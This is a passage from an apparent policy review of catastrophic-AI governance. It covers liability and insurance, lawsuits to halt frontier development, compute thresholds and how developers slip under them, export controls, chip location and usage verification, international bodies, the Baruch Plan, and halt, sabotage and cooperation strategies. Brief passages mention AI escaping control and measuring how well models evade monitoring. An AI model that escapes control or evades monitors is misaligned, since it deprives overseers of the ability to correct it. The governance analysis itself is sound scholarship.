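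Trout proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, up to a fixed cap. Making one party liable reduces litigation and the total that insurers might have to pay. Trout would set the cap well above the developer's assets, which already limit what it can pay, and require it to insure up to the cap. The cap therefore need not encourage carelessness. Trout estimates that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful. With a $200 billion cap, the expected payment in the trillion-dollar example doubles to $200 million, which is only a fifth of the expected harm. Trout's scheme is therefore for catastrophes that insurers could cover, and a government insurer would have to deal with anything larger.

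Whether insurers would make their customers safer is disputed. Monitoring is expensive, safety research also helps an insurer's competitors, and a strict insurer can lose customers. Trout replies that these problems would largely disappear for catastrophic AI risks, because insurers would have to pool their money to cover such large risks and the law would require customers to buy insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US reactors, sends its own engineers to inspect plants. Another insurer, owned by the power companies, requires them to join an industry body that also inspects plants. That body once told a utility's board and the federal regulator that the utility's two top executives had ignored warnings, and the executives were dismissed as a result.

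These examples show that insurers can monitor safety, but not how much safer the insurers made the reactors, because federal inspectors visited the same plants. The upper layers of cover are also untested, since the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. Engineers can model how a reactor's pumps and valves might fail, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI system's goals.

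### Insurers retreat

Insurers have so far mostly tried to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026 the body that drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market released exclusions for harm from generative AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. Leading cyber insurers, however, now explicitly cover security failures that AI causes, though often only for small sums.

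Insurers have little data on past AI losses, and they worry that one fault could hit many customers at once. Insurance normally relies on few customers having losses at the same time, as with house fires. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

The available cover is tiny compared with the possible harm. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is one four-thousandth of Trout's $200 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* notes that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares to the public, warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list almost every conceivable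 risk in such filings, but the head of Testudo, which insures AI risks, also said that billions of dollars of this cover "just doesn't exist".

If a legislature required catastrophe insurance today, it would have to choose between a low minimum that changed little and a high one that no developer could meet. The high minimum would amount to a ban unless the government insured losses above the limit of private cover, as it did for nuclear power. Some in the industry have asked for such a backstop, but if the government charged too little for it, taxpayers would subsidise the risk. Supporters of AI insurance also want it for different purposes. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants policies that build an AI insurance market to speed up the use of AI, while Weil wants insurers to slow down incautious developers.

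Insurers show some signs of the monitoring that Trout predicts. Before they cover an AI system, they often run simulations to estimate how likely it is to make errors, which is a kind of audit. But an insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a trillion-dollar disaster, so it has little reason to study how the two differ. Premiums also stop reflecting risk if courts don't hold companies liable, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on California's plans.

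### Bills that pull in opposite directions

Two proposals from 2026 define a catastrophe similarly, with thresholds of 100 victims or $1 billion in damage, but treat the developer very differently. Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would free a developer from liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Victims of the developer's ordinary negligence would then get no compensation from it. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, does not contain this shield, but under an amendment reported in Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026), it gives private citizens no new way to sue.

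The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would instead make developers strictly liable. Each developer that contributed to a model could owe the full damages, and a developer that published the model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to pass the cost to customers. But it doesn't require insurance or provide punitive damages for near misses, so a firm would still expect to pay no more than its assets are worth.

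Proposals in Washington are just as divided. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would make developers liable for defective AI products even if they had taken "all possible care", according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which two senators announced in October 2026, is closer to negligence. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The White House, by contrast, asked Congress in March 2026 to override state laws on developers' liability, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports. By mid-November Congress had not passed a law regulating AI.

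### Asking a court to stop development

Some plaintiffs now want courts to prevent harm instead of making companies pay for it afterward. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The timing alone does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause. In October eight states also sued OpenAI, asking for penalties and for a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

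In the broadest suit, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. To show that they have been harmed themselves, they say they had to divert resources from other work (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

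Such an order would avoid the main weakness of damages, because it would come before the disaster and would not depend on what the companies could pay. But a judge would have to act on a harm that has not happened and decide what "more capable" means. The order would also leave every other developer free to continue. The nonprofits' evidence includes the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that there is a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". The statement shows that Amodei foresaw a danger, but it is a personal estimate about AI as a whole, not a measurement of the risk from Anthropic's next model. If the case reaches the exchange of documents, the plaintiffs may obtain better evidence from inside the companies.

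## Why does so much of the work concern computing power?

A licence, an audit or a court order works only on a developer that the authorities know about. Much of the research therefore looks for something that governments can see and, if necessary, withhold, usually computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case in detail. The paper has 19 authors, from OpenAI, GovAI, several universities and elsewhere.

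AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and while one developer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can.

### What makes chips governable

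Sastry and colleagues point to four properties of computing power, including that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Computing power is excludable because whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, and quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type runs.

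The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips under contract. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. A rule that binds these three companies affects nearly every AI developer, but this mainly gives power to the few governments that can regulate the three companies.

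Detection is also of limited use. A satellite image can show a data centre, unless it is hidden underground, but not which models are running inside. Finding that out would require the owner to monitor customers' work and report on it, which raises privacy problems.

Sastry and colleagues argue against waiting to regulate AI until people are using it. A single copy of a finished model runs on few chips, they note, so a thief or anyone who downloads published weights can use it unnoticed. Training, however, needs a lot of hardware. They compare controlling that hardware to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

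### Seeing, steering and stopping

Researchers see three uses for compute in governing AI. Visibility means governments know who can build what. For example, cloud companies could report large training runs, or an international registry could record who owns each AI chip. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects or countries and away from others, which could include slowing AI progress as a whole. Enforcement means using the hardware to make a rule effective. Manufacturers could limit the connections between chips so that nobody could join too many into one system, or a chip could block a very large training run until several parties had approved it.

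The paper's authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable. Anyone who can withhold compute from a reckless developer can also withhold it from a competitor or a political opponent, and the paper lists concentration of power among the main risks. It recommends exempting small-scale computing and using these controls only for dangers serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

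### How a compute threshold works

Governments have set compute thresholds at two main levels. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26. The state laws described earlier use the same figure.

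For a language model, a common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

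6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is nearly four times the European threshold but under 40% of the American one. A model with twice as many parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, would need about 1.5 × 10^26 operations and exceed both thresholds.

Someone who knows only the hardware can make a similar estimate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 20,000 of these chips six months. In practice, chips run well below full speed, but newer ones are several times faster. A cloud company can therefore estimate the size of a customer's training run without seeing the code or data.

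Heim and Koessler chose compute mainly because regulators need an early signal. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training it, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. Research on scaling laws had found that more training compute predictably improves how well a model predicts text, which tends to accompany greater capabilities. And because compute is expensive, a compute threshold spares small companies.

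They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter. The developer of a model that crosses it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly calls thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models for closer attention.

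### Capability without more training compute

The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized the approach in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. Their reply is a fair answer to the complaint that compute measures risk badly, since a threshold used as a first filter can be crude. But it is weaker if dangerous models fall below the threshold, because they never get the tests that were supposed to follow.

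Better algorithms can make a compute threshold outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch equally capable models. Heim and Koessler knew about this trend but expected it to be gradual enough for regulators to keep up.

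They were less prepared for the growth of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the first stage, pretraining, partly because later stages usually added only about 1%. The AI Act counts the later stages too, which now looks like the better choice. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own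 index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the change roughly coincided with the new emphasis on reinforcement learning.

Developers and users can also use more compute when running a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by picking the best of many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. This effect has limits, since a model as old as GPT-4 might waste most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times the usual amount. A rule that counted compute at use would depend on what each user did with the model, which the developer can't report before release.

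A third way around the threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models. A campaign by Alibaba, which became known that September, involved 151 million exchanges.

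### Kaplan's statement

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that support Hooker's prediction. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. According to a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic colleague then clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. Counting every stage of training would therefore not have brought these models over the threshold.

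A filter that applied the 10^26 threshold to each model separately would have missed most of Anthropic's releases in 2026. The state laws are less affected by this problem, because their heaviest duties apply to any large developer that has trained even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded it. The European threshold is ten times lower and may still cover most of Anthropic's other models.

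The statement also counts against the idea that outsiders can estimate compute from public information, which Sastry and colleagues list first among their methods of visibility. Nesov had used prices and what was known about the hardware to estimate that training some Claude Opus models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks several of them took less than a third of that.

backslashN's main worry is about hidden projects. Some proposals for an international slowdown assume that inspectors can watch every cluster of chips large enough to build a dangerous model. An analyst at Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, which implies at least 20,000 for 10^26. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 20,000 chips need about 30 megawatts. That is a large industrial site, but it is far below the 100-megawatt class that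 had only about 140 members in 2023, so there would be many more buildings to check.

Nesov replied that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, somebody who knew the new methods would still need 10^26 to match it. Both figures are guesses, and the compute needed would fall with each further improvement. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company needs it for thousands of experiments as well as for the final training run, so controlling a country's or a company's total supply may still work even if a threshold for single models does not.

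### What else could trigger the rules?

Legislators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations and 81 would exceed 10^26, with the numbers rising faster each year. Regulators might not have the staff to oversee them all. A lower threshold also wouldn't solve the problem of distillation or of extra computing power used when a model runs, although *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that adding a second, smaller threshold might keep the approach workable.

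Another option is to regulate companies according to their size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework limited to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers. But the framework applies only to developers of very large models, so a company could still avoid regulation by training efficiently if the law defined "very large" by a fixed amount of compute. The framework also wouldn't cover a small team that modified a published model.

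Thresholds based on capabilities would be more direct, but they are limited by the evaluation gap described earlier. They also apply only after a developer has trained a model, which somebody could then steal.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike compute, this loss reflects improvements in algorithms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but objected that companies use different training texts and that the measure leaves out everything after pretraining. Kaplan also made the second objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Such a limit could also push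 developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Kaplan would instead combine capability tests with measures of how well models evade monitoring and how much of the research is done by AI, and give outside evaluators access to the companies.

California may regulate how AI companies use their compute. An expert panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that the state could also cap the compute a company gives to AI systems that do AI research. Neither measure is law yet. Such a cap would not depend on the size of any single model, but the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments,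 so an auditor would have to see how the company classifies its work. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Export controls

Governments have used controls on compute most forcefully against each other. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Companies can design products to stay just within a fixed technical threshold, as Nvidia then did by making chips with slower connections for the Chinese market. In 2023 the United States tightened the rules to cover those chips as well.

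Policy has since changed direction several times. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip exports to roughly 150 countries. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, reported that Anthropic wanted stronger controls while Microsoft thought the rule went too far. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful chip than export rules had allowed.

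These controls are mainly about national advantage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that they also serve safety, because a longer American lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. The race models partly support this argument, since close races are often the most dangerous. But in one model, a competitor that is behind and has a decent chance of winning gambles on an immature technology.

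ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on past trends, this should put the American laboratories 13 months ahead. Distillation closes about half of that gap, leaving a lead close to the seven months that Epoch AI finds by comparing released models. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling matters equally, each adds a little over three months. Halving China's compute again would then add about three months to the lead, while stopping distillation completely would add six or seven. The estimate for distillation rests on little evidence, and export controls didn't create the whole 16-fold gap, because American companies also spend much more.

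Smuggling reduces the effect by an unknown amount. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the pace assumed above, 10,000 chips are too few for a single run of 10^26 operations, while 140,000 are enough for seven at once.

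China's own production could eventually matter more. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, but Sastry and colleagues note that older methods might produce high-end chips, though considerably less efficiently. China was still short of chips in 2026, according to ChinaTalk. Export controls give it a strong reason to build a complete supply chain, and if it succeeded, the concentration of chip production that makes compute governable would disappear.

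### Can chips show what they are doing?

One way to combat smuggling is to verify each chip's location. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a method in 2024. A server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner without extracting the key and answering from somewhere closer.

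The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. By the end of that year, Nvidia had built optional software for such checks. Location checks are therefore fairly close to practical use, but they show only where a chip is, not what it is being used for.

Checking what chips are used for is much harder, and an agreement to limit training would depend on it. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes one method. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors collect the records from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to provide a training history that accounts for every fingerprint. The inspectors then repeat short parts of the training to check that the history is genuine.

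Random sampling reduces the number of chips that inspectors need to check. If a forbidden run uses 1% of the chips and inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, however many chips there are in total. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, and smuggled chips are in no registry, so verifying agreements depends on tracking sales from the factory onwards. Reinforcement learning is also hard to identify, because a model in this stage of training spends much of its time producing text, which looks a lot like serving customers.

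In 2024 Sastry and colleagues found that some compute-based measures were already in trials while others still needed fundamental research. Two years later, Fist and colleagues asked the government to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. Governments could count large data centres and require reports on training runs with existing technology. But nobody has yet shown that inspectors could check on a large scale what a rival's chips are doing without learning the rival's commercial or military secrets.

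## What is proposed for international control or a pause?

Even if inspectors could check a rival's chips, they would still need an agreement to let them in and an organisation to send them. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) found 49 proposals for international organisations and sorted them by function into seven models, most of which have well-known precedents. In the same year, Lewis Ho and colleagues designed four bodies that together cover the five functions in the table.

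| Function | Model body | Proposal by Ho and colleagues | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientists agree less about AI risk than about climate change, and companies hold much of the data |
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Standards may lag behind the technology, and states may not join |
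| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material |
| Do research jointly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | It could draw safety researchers away from the companies, and models could leak |
| Share benefits | The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative | It could spread dangerous capabilities |

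The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, which studied the Hugging Face breach. One critic had argued that the IPCC was a poor model for such a body because it followed almost two decades of international assessments. The objection may still apply to the panel's influence, since a body that only informs governments has more effect when scientists largely agree.

Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whether countries, rather than companies, meet standards. Each country would regulate its own developers, so foreign inspectors would see fewer company secrets than under a system like the IAEA's. Members would put up trade barriers against any country that had no certificate or that used AI from uncertified countries in its supply chains. But this penalty depends on members' willingness to give up trade, and few could afford to stop trading with the United States or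 China.

Inspection is the most common proposal. OpenAI's Sam Altman and colleagues, for example, proposed an authority that could audit AI systems and restrict their release. The IAEA's history suggests that such powers take a long time to build, and an AI agency that needed 40 years would probably arrive too late. States founded the IAEA in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it gained stronger verification powers in 1997, 40 years after its founding.

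Proposals for joint research range from a shared laboratory to a monopoly. Andrea Miotti proposes a monopoly in which one organisation would run the world's only facility for advanced AI and large training runs would be banned everywhere else. This would end the race if every state obeyed, but it would also give that organisation enormous power. Daniel Dewey, who suggested a similar monopoly, admitted that it might be politically impossible.

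Maas and Villalobos describe these models in detail but do not always assess how well they work. They warn that states have recently preferred to extend existing institutions rather than found new ones. Their review is therefore useful for learning what researchers have proposed, but much less so for judging what governments would accept.

### What can nuclear history teach?

Many of these proposals borrow from the control of nuclear technology. Hatz searched two indexes of academic journals, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. The 43 works that met the criteria fall into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

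Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear technology usually point out that AI is mostly software, that private companies develop it, and that it has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear strategy provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry. Failed nuclear policies serve as warnings, and old proposals for international control of nuclear technology make equally radical ideas about AI easier to discuss. Researchers can also learn from the differences, as when they conclude that inspectors should count chips because software cannot be tracked like uranium.

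This finding describes how researchers use the analogy and does not show that their lessons are correct. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case closely or that made no recommendations, so the selection probably underrepresents people who consider the comparison worthless.

The lessons can also conflict. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep research on fission secret. Katja Grace studied these efforts and found that their success was limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord is more sceptical of secrecy, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, despite its heavy security. He concludes that developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build powerful AI, since rivals would obtain the key ideas and stay close behind, leaving little time for it.

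### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan is the failure that researchers cite most often in arguments about international control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examine attempts between 1944 and 1951 to control atomic energy. During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill for international control. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American government study, proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and monopolize all dangerous nuclear work.

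According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson–Lilienthal report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, changed that approach before he presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (Williams 2005). He wanted swift penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks dragged on until it tested its own bomb in 1949.

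Zaidi and Dafoe ask how such a radical plan became official policy. They identify two conditions that helped, a technology so disruptive that it changes what seems politically possible and a sense of crisis in world affairs. Both were present after Hiroshima and the end of the war. But they find that support for such schemes can be "tenuous and cynical", since a government may back a plan it expects others to reject.

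The causes they give for the failure include growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Other writers emphasise one cause. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, stresses that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee republished the story as *The Baruch Plan* to help the country prepare for a second round of arms talks with Moscow.

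One case cannot show which of these explanations is right, because all the causes were present at once and we can't observe what would have happened with a fairer plan or a less suspicious Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this problem and add that the historical record may be biased. One case is also too little to estimate the probability that a similar plan for AI would fail.

A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. One great power formally proposed handing a decisive technology to an international body, so it is false that great powers would never consider it. No agreement followed, even though atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, so a visible catastrophe does not guarantee agreement. This second point is more discouraging for AI because AI has not yet caused a comparable catastrophe.

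A comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty adds some evidence. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible because both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Their argument is plausible, but the treaty also required much less of the existing nuclear powers than Baruch's plan had, because it let them keep their weapons.

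### Halt, sabotage or safety cooperation?

Barnett and Scher organise their research agenda around four scenarios. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue developing AI with little government involvement. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI first and then controls its development everywhere. In "Threat of Sabotage", states restrain each other by threatening to disrupt rival projects. In "Off Switch and Halt", which Barnett and Scher favour, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them.

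Barnett and Scher rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for a bad lock-in. No other scenario gets a low rating for more than one of these dangers. But they seem to assume in these ratings that the halt works, because they list the difficulty of implementing it as a separate drawback. A halt that one major power secretly ignored could be riskier than they rate it.

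The best-known version of deterrence by sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, for instance by attacking its data centres, and this threat would deter states from trying. The strategy also includes measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to make the United States more competitive.

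Other researchers would let the competition continue but have rivals cooperate on safety. The three strategies rest on different premises.

| Premise | Enforced halt | Threatened sabotage | Cooperation on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Superintelligence built soon would probably escape control | A rival's superintelligence would be intolerable, even if the rival could control it | Accidents and misuse threaten both sides, but competition is bearable |
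| What states must be able to see | Most large stocks of AI chips in the world | Rivals' leading projects | Whatever the other side agrees to share |
| What states must do | Accept inspection and stop together, perhaps for decades | Threaten attacks and be ready to carry them out | Exchange warnings and safety methods |
| What would defeat the strategy | A hidden project, or a major power that refuses to join | A project that rivals cannot find or reach, or a war | A race that is itself too dangerous, or deep distrust |

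#### How large is the danger?

The case for a halt depends on the strongest claim about the danger. A halt would last until researchers had good reason to be confident that further progress was safe, which Barnett and Scher say might take decades. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% may think that risk too small to justify decades without new medicines and higher incomes. Barnett and Scher reply that governments that disagree about the risk can still build the off switch now and decide later whether to halt, and that it would also help against terrorism. This is a good answer to the objection about lost benefits, but an organisation able to shut down AI projects anywhere would be dangerous in the wrong hands as soon as it was ready.

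Deterrence by sabotage doesn't depend on whether AI is hard to control. A government that expected engineers to solve that problem would still fear a rival with a superintelligence it could control, so the strategy can appeal to security officials who dismiss talk of extinction. But it prevents only bids for dominance that rivals regard as intolerable. If every state advanced at the same speed, none would have a reason to attack, and all of them could lose control of their AI together.

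#### What can states see?

Sabotage requires less information than a halt because spies need to find only the leading projects. Barnett and Scher think these projects are probably highly visible while frontier training needs so many chips, but they warn that this could change. Kaplan's figures on training compute suggest that it may already be changing.

The attacker also has to judge timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, using uncertain intelligence about how close the rival is. Striking too early may start a war over an ordinary product, and waiting too long makes the threat useless. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war in this scenario as high. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively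 easy. If they are right, governments have to manage this danger whether or not they adopt MAIM as a policy.

Hatz also reviews work by Baum and colleagues, who suggest that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Hatz groups this with MAIM as deterrence, but the two ideas conflict. If the threat of retaliation is credible, rivals will hesitate to sabotage a state's data centres, so that state can build superintelligence. The outcome would depend on how much each side fears war compared with a rival's success, and no nuclear precedent settles this.

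#### What will rivals agree to?

Cooperation on safety requires the least of governments. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, some of which failed. He found that simple measures need little trust. Complex ones, such as permissive action links (locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon), need close technical work in which each side risks revealing secrets. For AI, an emergency telephone line would be one of the easier measures. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities would be harder, because a good test can reveal what a country's best models can do.

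There is some evidence that the easier forms of international cooperation are achievable. Maas and Villalobos cite von Ingersleben's finding that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. American and Chinese companies also signed the same voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

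The main objection to this kind of cooperation is that it does not stop the race. In one of the race models described earlier, states are tempted to deploy technology sooner when it is safer. Supporters can reply that warnings and joint testing build the trust and technical skill that a stricter agreement would need. States could then move from one strategy to another, and Barnett and Scher ask how a standoff based on sabotage might develop into a verified agreement. Safety cooperation is the easiest strategy to begin, but if Barnett and Scher are right about the danger, it would not be enough by itself.

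### Pacing in 2026

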